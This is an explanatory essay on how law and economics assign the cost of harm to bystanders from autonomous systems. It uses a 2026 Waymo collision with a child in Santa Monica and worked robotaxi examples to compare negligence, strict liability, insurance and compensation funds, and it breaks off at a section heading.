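# Who absorbs residual risk when autonomous systems fail in shared public spaces

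## What is residual risk, and who can be made to carry it?

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after the precautions people have actually taken. Any machine that moves or acts among strangers poses some. Self-driving cars, delivery drones, trading algorithms and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online for a user) add a complication, because nobody is directing the machine when it does harm. Lawmakers can make the manufacturer liable, make the operator liable and require it to insure, or set up a fund that pays victims directly.

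Two useful tests for comparing these arrangements are whether an injured bystander is compensated and whether the developer gains by making the system safer. A *bystander* is someone harmed by a system who did not buy it, use it or agree to the risk. The *developer* is the firm that designs the system and can change how it behaves. The *operator* is the person or firm that puts it to work.

### A collision in Santa Monica

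At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a driverless Jaguar belonging to the robotaxi company Waymo was heading north past a queue of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car in the queue and hurried into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, which had just dropped off a passenger and was empty, was traveling at 17 mph. It braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the side of the street and reported minor injuries. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, which gives no probable cause.

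Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph and estimates that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo's published model of an attentive driver starts from the car's own speed and position before the emergency, so a comparison of this kind tests the braking, but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a line of parents dropping off children. The limit on that stretch was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet back. Five days after the crash, the federal road-safety regulator responded to this concern by opening an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

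Suppose the investigators find nothing to criticise, and the car did as well as its makers could reasonably manage. If the girl had broken her leg and needed surgery, and a parent had to stop work for two months (details invented for this example), there would still be a large bill.

The family, their health insurer or a public health programme could bear the loss. The car's owner or operator might have to pay, or the developer might. In Santa Monica, Waymo filled both roles, although Jaguar built the vehicle. An industry pool or the taxpayer could also cover the loss.

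In the United States, most of these parties already share the cost of ordinary car crashes. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) puts the economic cost of one year's crashes at $340 billion, which IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* still gives as the government's latest estimate. Private insurers paid about 54 percent, victims 23 percent, third parties such as delayed motorists, charities and health care providers 14 percent, and public revenues 9 percent. The public share is larger for hospital bills. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, was the primary payer for 39 percent of medical costs among crash victims aged 18 or under who were admitted to hospital.

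Those shares cover only economic costs. Blincoe and colleagues also put a value on pain, disability and lost years of life, which raises the total to $1.37 trillion. Lost quality of life makes up three-quarters of that total, and victims bear that part themselves unless somebody pays them damages.

### Accepting a risk and paying for it

Safety engineers use the term "residual risk" without reference to payment. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the risk remaining after protective measures. A note distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user adds more. For a robotaxi, the designer's measures include the sensors and the braking software. The operator can add its own, such as keeping its cars off school streets at 8:30 a.m. NIST's *residual risk*,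 from the US standards institute, defines the term in much the same way for computer security.

An international risk-management standard, quoted on BCMpedia's wiki page *Residual Risk*, adds that residual risk can include unidentified risks and can also be called "retained risk." That term suits a company deciding which of its own losses to insure, but it fits bystanders badly. A company may accept a small chance of hitting a child, but the child suffers the broken leg and bears its cost unless a legal rule shifts that cost to someone else.

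Engineers also speak of tolerable risk, which Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013) defines as risk that is accepted in a given context based on society's current values. A finding that a risk is tolerable determines whether the machine may run, but not who pays for the harm. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles a year and, even with its operator's precautions, seriously injures one person every 10 million miles, at a cost of $1 million per injury. The residual risk is five injuries, or $5 million, a year. A regulator might well tolerate that, particularly if human drivers do worse, but its approval would still leave the five victims to bear the $5 million.

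Suppose a cheap change to the software would have prevented two of the five injuries. All five still belong to the residual risk, because the operator and developer did not make the change. But only those two reflect a lack of reasonable care, and several legal rules depend on that difference.

### The basic legal terms

Most of these rules belong to tort law, which lets people sue for harm outside any contract. Its default rule for accidents is negligence, which makes a party liable only for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. In the fleet example, two victims have a good claim and three have none, even if they were blameless. Some countries soften this result. In China, according to *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* (2025), the party responsible for a motor vehicle may owe a pedestrian part of the loss even when that party was not at fault.

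Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careful, as courts have long required of people who blast with explosives. All five victims have a claim under this rule, but they must still show what caused their injuries, and they need a defendant with money.

Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. American lawyers usually call it strict, though Open Casebook's *Products Liability* says it now has so many caveats that "strict" is probably no longer the best word. The largest caveat is that the product must have a defect. A drive shaft that falls off is plainly defective. But a car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow and still hits a child at 6 mph may have no defect, and then its maker owes her nothing under this rule.

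Under liability insurance, an insurer pays the damages that its customer owes to other people. The customer avoids ruin, and the victim gains some protection against a judgment-proof defendant, meaning one with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. But ordinary liability insurance pays nothing when the operator is not liable.

Recourse is the right of whoever paid the victim to recover the money from another responsible party. Lawyers call it subrogation when an insurer takes over the claim of the person it has paid. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules for driverless cars, for example, the owner or manager of a fully automated vehicle is liable to the victim and can then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer under product liability.

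A compensation fund, financed by levies or taxes, pays victims without requiring them to sue whoever caused the harm. The girl with the broken leg would have to show that her case met the fund's conditions, but not that 17 mph was too fast. Whether the crash costs the developer anything depends on who pays into the fund and how the levy is set.

### First payer and final payer

The party that first compensates a victim often does not bear the final loss. British law separates the two roles deliberately. When an authorised self-driving car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and may then claim against the company responsible, as *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* (2026) describes. The first payer matters most to the girl's family, who need someone solvent to pay them soon. The final payer matters more for prevention,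 because a developer has little financial reason to prevent losses it does not end up paying for.

An insurer with a right to recover what it has paid may still struggle to do so. After an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, in what is widely regarded as the first fatal crash of its kind, the ride-hailing company, the technology supplier and the vehicle manufacturer all faced claims. *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* notes that a design flaw and a failure of day-to-day management are hard to tell apart while the system is running. An insurer has to distinguish them to recover its money.

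Blincoe and colleagues give some evidence of how often money moves this way after ordinary crashes. They report that private insurance covered 41.7 percent of the medical costs of older people admitted to hospital after a crash, compared with 7.5 percent for their other injuries. They presume that motor insurers account for the gap, by paying directly or reimbursing someone else. They also note that health insurers are less likely to pursue small bills. When a claim would cost more to pursue than it would recover, the first payer bears the cost. So recourse probably shifts a good deal of money after serious injuries and much less after minor ones.

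The firm that pays last may also pass the loss on, as when companies raise fares or insurers raise premiums. By the same estimates, people not directly involved in crashes bear roughly three-quarters of the economic cost, or $261 billion in 2019, through premiums, taxes and time lost in traffic. Spreading the loss helps victims, because few families could absorb the cost of a serious injury alone. It is less clear that it makes cars safer, because a premium that rises equally for everyone does not single out the maker of a dangerous car.

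### Why a bystander is different from a customer

A passenger who distrusts robotaxis can take the bus, or ride only if the fare is low enough. The company can warn passengers of hazards and set out in its terms who bears which losses. A pedestrian gets no such warning, has agreed to no terms, and can't avoid the risk by refusing to ride. Pedestrians also pay no fare, so the company loses no revenue from them when its cars become more dangerous.

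The leading American judgment on this difference arose from a crash involving a Rambler station wagon, which Sandra Elmore and her husband bought in March 1962. About six weeks and 2,751 miles later, a driver behind her saw sparks under the car, as if a lump of metal had dropped onto the road. The Rambler swerved onto the wrong side and hit Anna Waters's vehicle. Both women sued the manufacturer and the dealer. The trial judge ended the case before the defendants had to answer it.

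In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that a bystander may sue under strict product liability just as a buyer may. If anything, the court wrote, bystanders deserve "greater protection" where injury to them is foreseeable, because buyers can at least inspect a car and choose a reputable maker and dealer. The court held the dealer liable as well, reasoning that a victim may be able to reach only one of the two firms and that the firms can divide the cost between themselves afterwards in the course of their business. They can do so through their contract with each other, whereas Waters had no contract with either firm.

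One judge objected, in a dissent reprinted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, that a seller's liability to a user rests on warranty, the promise that comes with a sale, and that a bystander has received no such promise. The judge added that a seller's ability to buy insurance is no reason to make it pay without fault. The insurance objection has some force, since being able to insure against a loss does not by itself determine who ought to pay for it. The warranty objection is weaker. California's judges had already refused to let manufacturers limit this liability by contract, and a duty that a contract cannot remove is hard to explain as part of the bargain. Other courts mostly agreed with California. An Arizona court wrote in *Caruth v. Mariani* (1970) that every state with strict product liability had extended it to bystanders when asked to.

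*Elmore* gave bystanders an equal right to sue over defects. It does not help the girl in the blameless Santa Monica accident, where by assumption there is no defect.

### When the only loss is money

Tort law provides compensation for injury and property damage much more readily than for purely financial loss, which lawyers call pure economic loss. An injured adult can claim lost wages along with the hospital bill, because the lost wages result from the injury. A café that loses a morning's trade because police closed the street after a crash usually gets nothing, even if the driver was careless.

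Courts have several reasons for the restriction. One crash can cost thousands of people a little money each, and a defendant could neither foresee nor insure the total. Much of the loss is somebody else's gain, since the customers who could not reach the café bought their coffee elsewhere. Businesses can also often protect themselves by contract or insurance. Still, the amounts are substantial. Blincoe and colleagues put the cost of congestion caused by crashes, mainly lost time, wasted fuel and pollution, at $36 billion in 2019, more than the $31 billion of medical costs. Delayed motorists ordinarily cannot claim their share.

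The restriction has exceptions, including fraud and some kinds of professional advice, and its scope varies by country. Its effect is limited on the road, where the worst losses are physical, but it matters much more in some other places where people encounter machines they did not choose.

Roads, the low airspace that delivery drones use, financial markets and the open internet are comparable because people in each are exposed to strangers' systems without having dealt with the firms behind them. A car or a falling drone usually injures one person or a few and leaves wreckage to examine, while a faulty trading algorithm takes money from many accounts within seconds, and its effects mix with other traders' reactions. Investors chose to enter the market, so they are less clearly bystanders than a child walking to school. An AI agent might delete one stranger's files or repeat the same mistake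 against thousands of people, and the victims may have no way to find out whose agent it was.

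## How does the choice of payer change what a developer spends on safety?

A developer can nearly always make a machine a little safer by spending more on testing, better sensors or slower routes past schools. How much it spends depends partly on how much of the remaining harm it expects to pay for. The economic account of this choice goes back to Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Calabresi argued that accident law, besides doing justice, should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) surveys the mathematical version economists have developed since.

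### The accident model

Let *x* be a developer's yearly spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. The total cost to society is then

*x* + *p(x)h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Each further dollar of care lowers the chance of an accident by less than the dollar before it. The total is smallest where one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm, and economists call that level of care efficient.

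A hypothetical company develops and runs a small robotaxi fleet and can choose among three safety budgets. An accident would cost a bystander and their family $10 million (all the numbers are invented).

| Yearly safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
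| $300,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 |

The efficient safety budget is $300,000. Raising it to $1 million would cost another $700,000 but prevent only $300,000 more in expected harm. So even an efficient developer leaves someone to bear a residual risk of $500,000 a year.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for its own precautions and for every accident, so its total cost equals society's. It spends $300,000 on precautions because that amount minimizes the total. A court only has to measure the harm, and doesn't need to know what precautions cost or which ones the developer took.

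Under negligence, a court must first decide what counts as reasonable care. If it correctly sets the standard at $300,000, a developer that spends less is liable for every accident and faces an expected bill of $1 million. A developer that meets the standard pays only the $300,000 and would gain nothing by spending more. The developer therefore spends $300,000, as it would under strict liability. Shavell credits a 1973 article by John Prather Brown with the proof that both rules lead to efficient care.

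Under negligence, bystanders bear the $500,000. The girl in Santa Monica would be equally likely to be hit under either rule, but the developer would have to pay for her surgery only under strict liability.

### Whether the fleet should run at all

The number of people hurt depends on both how carefully the developer drives and how much it drives, which is called the activity level.

Suppose the fleet is worth $600,000 a year to its owner and riders, before subtracting safety spending and accident losses. Even with efficient care, it costs society $300,000 in safety spending and $500,000 in expected injuries to bystanders, so running it leaves people $200,000 worse off overall. A strictly liable developer would bear the full $800,000 and shut the fleet down. Under negligence, the developer pays only for safety, so it keeps the fleet running and comes out $300,000 ahead, while bystanders bear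 the injury losses.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses taxis to argue that the liability rule affects how much people drive. Under negligence, drivers who take due care have no liability costs, so competition pushes fares down to a level that leaves out pedestrians' injuries, and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, the fare includes the expected cost of those injuries, and demand falls. Courts could in principle treat a needless trip as negligent, but they would have to work out how much driving is worthwhile, and they seldom try.

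American courts mostly reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts the requirement that an activity be dangerous but rejects the requirement that it be uncommon, because the latter exempts hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas however dangerous they are. Driving is also common, but if Shavell is right, the spread of driverless cars is no reason to relax strict liability for them.

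The argument for closing the $600,000 fleet assumes that no other accidents would replace the ones it causes. If its riders went back to driving and caused more injuries than the robotaxis had, the closure would make the streets more dangerous. Human drivers are usually liable only for negligence, so making robotaxi operators alone pay for accidents that involve no negligence could push people toward driving even when it is riskier. Holding both strictly liable would avoid this.

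### What the results assume

Shavell's 1980 article states its simplifications explicitly. It assumes that everyone is risk-neutral, so a 5 percent chance of losing $10 million is no worse than a certain loss of $500,000. It also assumes that courts and lawyers cost nothing, and it measures welfare by adding up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.

Risk-neutrality poorly describes a family with a large surgery bill, though insurance reduces the problem. According to Shavell's survey, risk aversion gives little reason to prefer either liability rule once developers can buy liability insurance and victims can buy accident insurance. This offers bystanders limited reassurance, since many people have little or no accident insurance.

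Ignoring distribution is more serious here. A measure that treats a dollar lost by a pedestrian like a dollar lost by a robotaxi company rates negligence and strict liability as equally good at encouraging care, even though negligence leaves the pedestrian unpaid when the company has taken due care. The model is useful for predicting what developers will spend, but whether bystanders receive compensation has to be checked separately.

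Legal costs can also change the ranking. Shavell's survey cites estimates that the liability system consumes a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If a $10 million claim used up another $10 million in legal costs, strict liability would add $500,000 a year to the cost of the careful fleet, while a perfectly working negligence rule would add nothing, because nobody would sue a developer known to have taken care. This calculation probably overstates the legal costs of strict liability. The estimates are averages that include many cases decided on fault, and a strict liability case should be cheaper to resolve because nobody has to argue about care. Shavell concludes that either rule could cost more overall, because strict liability produces more claims but negligence claims are more expensive.

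The model also assumes that developers know their risks and respond to them rationally. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects reasons why firms may not, focusing mainly on companies building the most advanced AI systems. Founders can be overconfident, and a race for market share can crowd out safety work. Safety research also often has a large upfront cost, and rivals can copy the results, so the developer that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Each of these problems can keep safety spending too low even when the liability rule is right.

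### A developer that cannot pay

The most studied failure involves a judgment-proof developer, one that can't pay the full damages it might owe. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) points out that a party with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as it would a $30,000 one, because it can lose no more than it has.

If the robotaxi developer is strictly liable and has $4 million in assets, it minimizes its expected cost by spending nothing on safety. Without safety spending, it has a 10 percent chance of losing the $4 million, for an expected loss of $400,000. Spending $300,000 on safety lowers that chance to 5 percent but raises the total expected cost to $500,000.

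The $300,000 budget cuts the yearly chance of an accident by five percentage points, so on average it saves the developer 5 percent of what an accident would cost it. A strictly liable developer will therefore pay for the precautions only if it expects an accident to cost it more than $6 million, since 5 percent of $6 million is $300,000. The same threshold applies to several of the other failures below.

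Under negligence, the threshold is only $3 million. Meeting the standard removes the developer's liability, so spending $300,000 on care saves it, on average, 10 percent of what it would pay for an accident, compared with 5 percent under strict liability. A developer with $4 million would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability.

Bystanders are slightly better off under negligence, even though they receive no compensation. Under strict liability they face a 10 percent annual chance of an accident, and the developer can pay only $4 million of the $10 million in harm, so their uncompensated loss averages $600,000 a year. Under negligence the chance of an accident falls to 5 percent, and their loss averages $500,000. Strict liability alone can therefore fail to make a thinly capitalised developer spend enough on safety, while compensating victims only in part.

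It also no longer prevents developers from running fleets that should not run. The developer with $4 million faces an expected bill of $400,000, so it would operate the $600,000 fleet even though, without precautions, that fleet now costs society $1 million.

These thresholds treat the safety budget as separate from the assets a victim could seize. If safety spending instead reduces those assets, each dollar spent on care is one the developer can no longer lose in court, which makes care slightly cheaper. The strict liability threshold then drops from $6 million to $5.7 million. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports a bigger change, with strict liability producing more care than negligence once care costs money. The ranking of the two rules doesn't reverse with the numbers here, but it evidently depends on how the model treats safety spending.

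Lawmakers can respond by keeping such developers out. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) studies a rule that lets only parties with enough assets engage in a risky activity. In the robotaxi example, a requirement just above $6 million would leave only developers that choose to take care. But it would also exclude some worthwhile fleets. A fleet worth $1.5 million a year benefits society by $500,000 even if its owner has $4 million in assets and takes no precautions. Shavell finds that, because of such cases, the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm.

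Another approach is to make a richer party liable as well, as the law does when it holds employers responsible for their employees' accidents. This works best when the richer party has some control over the risk. Making a homeowner liable for an accident caused by a truck on its way to deliver their parcel would do little good.

### Insurance and moral hazard

Compulsory insurance directly addresses the problem of unpaid victims. Few developers with $4 million in assets would buy full cover voluntarily. Such a developer expects to lose $400,000 a year without insurance. If it bought insurance and took care, it would pay $300,000 for safety and at least $500,000 in premiums, mostly to cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A firm that strongly dislikes risk might buy cover anyway, but in Shavell's 1986 model even a cautious party goes without insurance if its assets are below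 a certain level.

Once the law requires full cover, the bystander gets paid. What happens to safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

If the insurer can't observe the developer's precautions, it has to charge the same premium whatever the developer does. Spending $300,000 on safety then doesn't lower the developer's premium, so it spends nothing. This fall in care when somebody else bears the loss is called moral hazard. The insurer will anticipate it and charge $1 million, the expected harm from a careless fleet. The developer ends up paying $200,000 more than if it could have proved that it was careful, so it has its own reason to let the insurer inspect its precautions.

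If the insurer can see how careful a developer is, it charges a careless one $1 million and a careful one $500,000. Spending the $300,000 safety budget now saves the developer $500,000 in premiums, so it spends the money. This works even for the developer with $4 million, which could not pay for a $10 million accident but can afford a yearly premium that reflects its chance of causing one. How closely real insurers watch the firms they cover is disputed, and Trout cites documented cases on both sides.

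Likewise, a compensation fund financed by a flat levy, identical for every fleet of a given size, pays bystanders but gives the developer no reason to spend anything on safety. A levy that fell by $500,000 when the developer took the precautions would restore the efficient choice.

Insurers that can't observe how careful a customer is sometimes make the customer keep part of the risk. Here the developer would have to bear more than $6 million of each accident itself, leaving less than $4 million for the insurer. A large company could do this, but a developer with only $4 million to lose could not. Shavell's article on asset requirements notes that the premium makes the problem a little worse, because money already paid to the insurer is no longer at stake in an accident.

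Compulsory insurance can therefore reduce safety. A developer with $8 million and no insurance would spend the $300,000, since it has more than $6 million to lose. If the law made it buy full cover at a flat premium, it would not spend the money. For this reason, Shavell finds that an asset requirement may be better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care. However, his comparison is about incentives, and he discusses paying victims only briefly, at the end. A pedestrian hit by the developer's car would benefit greatly from an insurer that will pay $10 million, even if the insurance does nothing to prevent the crash.

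A tax could give the developer the same incentive as a care-based premium. Each year, the state would charge the developer for the harm its fleet was expected to cause, $1 million or $500,000 depending on its precautions, whether or not anyone got hurt. But the state would have to know how dangerous each fleet is, which is as hard for the state as for an insurer. Bystanders would also receive none of the money unless the state passed it on.

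### A developer that pays only part of the damages

Courts often divide responsibility among several parties. After a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla was found 33 percent liable and the driver 67 percent, so Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $42.5 million, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*.

Suppose a strictly liable robotaxi developer expects to pay 33 percent of the damages, or $3.3 million per accident. Without precautions, its expected payment is $330,000. Precautions cost $300,000 and reduce the expected payment to $165,000, for a total of $465,000, so the developer spends nothing on them. Precautions would save it money only if it expected to pay more than 60 percent of the damages, which is the same $6 million threshold as before. Under negligence, a 30 percent share would be enough, so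 a developer with a 33 percent share would take precautions, but only by a small margin.

Whoever bears the other 67 percent also has a reason to prevent accidents, but may be unable to. A separate fleet operator can keep cars away from schools at certain hours but can't rewrite the braking software. According to Shavell's survey, when several parties can each reduce a risk and act independently, each must face the whole loss to take the right amount of care, and strict liability that splits the loss among them can't achieve that. The problem disappears if they act together, because they then bear the loss jointly. An operator and a developer might manage this by contract, with the operator paying more for safer software or passing its losses back to the developer. Recourse has a similar effect when the money is actually recovered.

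Gaps in the law of damages have the same effect as sharing. Suppose $4.5 million of the $10 million harm is purely financial loss that courts do not compensate. A strictly liable developer then expects to pay $5.5 million per accident, which is below the threshold. Undervaluing the victim's loss has the same effect. Courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so they award little for children and the elderly. Shavell suggests adding fines paid to the state, which would make the developer pay more without changing what the family receives.

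### Harm that nobody traces

Some accidents lead to no payment because the injurer is never found or the victim never sues. If only half of its accidents lead to payment, a strictly liable developer expects to pay $5 million for each accident, and again spends nothing on precautions. Smaller gaps in liability can have the same effect when combined. A developer that bears 80 percent of the damages in 70 percent of its accidents expects to bear only 56 percent overall, so it takes no precautions, even though it would pass the 60 percent test with either gap alone.

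The textbook remedy is to multiply damages. If only a share *q* of harms leads to payment, the court awards 1/*q* times the harm in those cases. With *q* at one-half, the developer pays $20 million after half of its accidents, so its expected payment returns to $10 million per accident and spending the $300,000 becomes worthwhile.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award more than the harm done only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They think the law's focus on how outrageous the conduct was or how rich the defendant is fits poorly with the goal of deterrence. By their reasoning, a company that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra because it might not be caught, while ordinary damages are enough when a robotaxi hits a child in front of witnesses, because the collision is almost certain to be noticed.

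The multiplier works only if the developer has enough assets to pay. With *q* at one-half and damages at $20 million, the developer needs more than $12 million in assets, twice the earlier figure, before it will take care. The multiplier also improves safety without compensating bystanders who could not identify the machine that hurt them, while those who can identify it may receive more than they lost.

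*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes punitive damages for a different gap, AI catastrophes too large for anyone to insure. No court could collect hundreds of billions of dollars from a company after such an event. The company would become insolvent and escape most of the bill, much as it would if no one could identify it. That is a reason to charge it more for smaller accidents and near misses that reveal the same danger, but a court would then have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened.

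Sometimes a victim can name several possible causes but not the actual one. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Under that rule, a developer responsible for 40 percent of a type of untraceable harm would never pay, while one responsible for 60 percent would pay for all of it. Under proportional liability, each would pay its percentage of the damages in every case. Shavell shows that this gives developers the right incentive to spend on safety if courts estimate the percentages correctly.

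### Courts that misjudge care

Negligence works so well in the basic example partly because the court knows that $300,000 is the right amount. In practice a court sees one accident, some of the developer's records and the testimony of experts who disagree.

The effect of a court's mistake depends on whether it sets the standard too low or too high. If the court would excuse a developer that had taken no precautions, the developer takes none, and bystanders bear $1 million a year in losses. If the court demands the $1 million budget, the developer does better to ignore the standard, spend $300,000 on precautions and pay for its accidents, at a total cost of $800,000, which in effect puts it under strict liability. A standard that is only a little too high causes waste. If compliance cost $700,000, the developer would comply because that is less than $800,000, even if the extra precautions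 were nearly useless.

Unpredictable mistakes by courts tend to push safety spending up, because a developer that isn't sure how a court will judge its testing may do more than is reasonable to avoid being found liable. Because of these mistakes, careful developers also sometimes pay damages, which happens to give blameless victims some compensation and discourage fleets that are not worth running.

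A deeper problem with negligence is that courts can't see some precautions at all. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. For a software company, it might be how hard engineers looked for rare failures before a release, or how many doubtful results they followed up. If no court can check this work, it can't be part of the legal standard, and a developer gains nothing under negligence by doing it well. Under strict liability, the developer gains from any precaution that prevents accidents, whether or not a court can see it. This is a strong argument for strict liability for autonomous systems, because much of the care that goes into them happens inside the company, long before the machine operates near bystanders.

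### Bystanders who can take care

In the example so far, only the developer could prevent accidents, but sometimes the victim can help. Suppose pedestrians near the fleet's routes could reduce the chance of an accident from 5 to 4 percent by walking to the marked crossings, which would take time and trouble worth $50,000 a year. This would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing.

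In the simplest version of the model, full compensation removes pedestrians' reason to take care, because an accident leaves them no worse off. In practice, people still try not to get hit, because damages do not undo pain. Where that is not enough, the law can use strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who failed to take reasonable care. Pedestrians then use the crossings, since otherwise they would bear the $500,000 of expected harm themselves.

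How much people drive and walk is harder to control. Under negligence, drivers drive too much because they do not pay for blameless accidents. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, careful pedestrians walk too much, in the model, because drivers pay for their accidents. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care can lead both to take the right care and choose the right amount of activity. Each would have to bear the whole loss, which a payment from one to the other can't achieve.

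A rule outside ordinary liability can make both the developer and the victim face the full cost of an accident. The developer would pay the state for all the harm it caused, and the victim would receive nothing. Under the model's assumptions this gives both of them ideal incentives, but the injured girl's family would have to bear all of its own losses. Shavell advises choosing between negligence and strict liability by asking whose activity is more important to control. For robotaxis that seems to be the company's, because it can add or withdraw thousands of cars, while a child has to get to school.

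When two driverless cars collide, liability payments can cancel out. Suppose each car's passengers suffer $100,000 of harm. With no liability, each side bears its own $100,000. If each side must compensate the other, it pays $100,000 and receives $100,000 for its own loss, so it still has only $100,000 at stake in a crash that cost $200,000. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, concludes that strict manufacturer liability would tend to leave accident risks among such cars where they would be with no liability. He proposes that damages go to the state, so that the payments no longer cancel. This problem doesn't arise when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, because the pedestrian pays the developer nothing.

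### Passengers and pedestrians

A developer faces pressure from its customers, who can leave, as well as from the law. Economists therefore separate product accidents, which injure a firm's customers, from accidents that injure strangers.

Suppose the $10 million harm falls on a passenger and the fleet sells one million rides a year. Without precautions, each ride carries $1.00 of expected harm. The precautions cost 30 cents a ride and reduce that to 50 cents. A passenger who knows this will pay the extra 30 cents, so the developer will take the precautions even if nobody can sue it. If the harm falls on pedestrians instead, the precautions add 30 cents to the fare and give the passenger nothing in return, so a rival that skips them wins the business.

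This protection depends largely on what passengers know. If they know only the average risk of all robotaxis, a developer that makes its own cars safer can't charge more for it, so without liability no developer will do it. If passengers underestimate the average, they will also take too many rides. Strict liability and negligence both correct the first problem, but only strict liability corrects the second, because it adds the cost of accidents to the fare.

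*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that liability to customers is often not worth its legal costs for widely sold products such as cars and drugs, because customers' reactions and safety regulation already encourage firms to make these products safe. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defend product liability in a reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. The dispute matters less for bystanders, because Polinsky and Shavell find a stronger case for making firms liable to strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill.

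Some safety measures, such as better brakes, protect both passengers and pedestrians. Passengers may also avoid a company whose car has hit a child, either out of disgust or because they worry about what else the car will fail to detect, and a city may withdraw the company's permission to operate. These reactions give a developer some reason to protect strangers even without liability, but they are strongest after a crash that makes the news. A company that injures many people in separate crashes, with no footage and no well-known victim, can lose hardly any riders.

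## What must a person hit by a self-driving car prove against its maker?

In most of the United States, a pedestrian who sues the maker of a self-driving car must prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Lawyers call this strict liability, but proving that a design is defective usually means proving that the maker should have chosen a different one, which is close to proving negligence.

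### The tests for a defect

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's design, for example because the factory installed a sensor incorrectly. Driving software rarely has this kind of defect, because every car receives the same copy. Most claims about software therefore concern its design or the warnings that came with it.

Florida courts judge designs by two tests, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect when used in a way the maker intended or could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the danger, and that leaving it out made the product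 not reasonably safe. A victim in Florida may rely on either test or both, but some other states require the risk-utility test.

Neither test requires the safest possible design, and in Florida both depend on what engineers knew when the maker built the product. In the earlier example of a fleet that injures five people a year, a cheap software change would have prevented two of those injuries. Those two people could win under the risk-utility test if they identified the change and proved that it would have prevented their injuries, but the other three would probably lose.

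A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that is neither obvious nor known to the user. Florida lets bystanders bring this claim even though the warning would have gone to somebody else. In one case the court cited, a woman sued a paint manufacturer for failing to warn the painters at her workplace about fumes that harmed her. Such claims are weakest on causation. If the user never read the label, a better one would ordinarily have made no difference, unless the maker's conduct kept the user from reading it.

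### Why learned software is expensive to put on trial

The consumer-expectations test works well when everyone knows what a product should do. For example, everyone knows that a steering wheel should stay attached. But few people have a settled view of how a driverless car traveling at 17 mph should respond when a child steps out from behind an SUV, and a pedestrian has even less reason than a buyer to have formed one. California's Supreme Court addressed the same kind of problem in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about a car's wheel assembly, by limiting the test to failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Technical questions go to the risk-utility test.

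That test assumes that an expert can describe the alternative design. An expert can propose moving a fuel tank or shielding it. But much of a self-driving car's behaviour comes from a neural network trained on examples, so there may be no line of code that made the car brake late. The alternative might be a different set of training examples, and retraining on them could change how the car behaves in thousands of other situations. A network that brakes sooner for half-hidden children may also brake for shadows and cause rear-end collisions.

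To show that the alternative design is better overall, the victim's experts would ideally run it on the sensor recordings from the crash and on a large sample of ordinary driving. The maker has the recordings and the simulator, and it usually employs the only engineers who know the system well. A law firm may finance the experts' work for a share of the damages if the claim is worth $10 million, but probably not if the victim has a broken leg, because the experts could cost more than the claim is worth. In that case the maker pays nothing for the injury, even if its design was defective.

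### A crash in Key Largo

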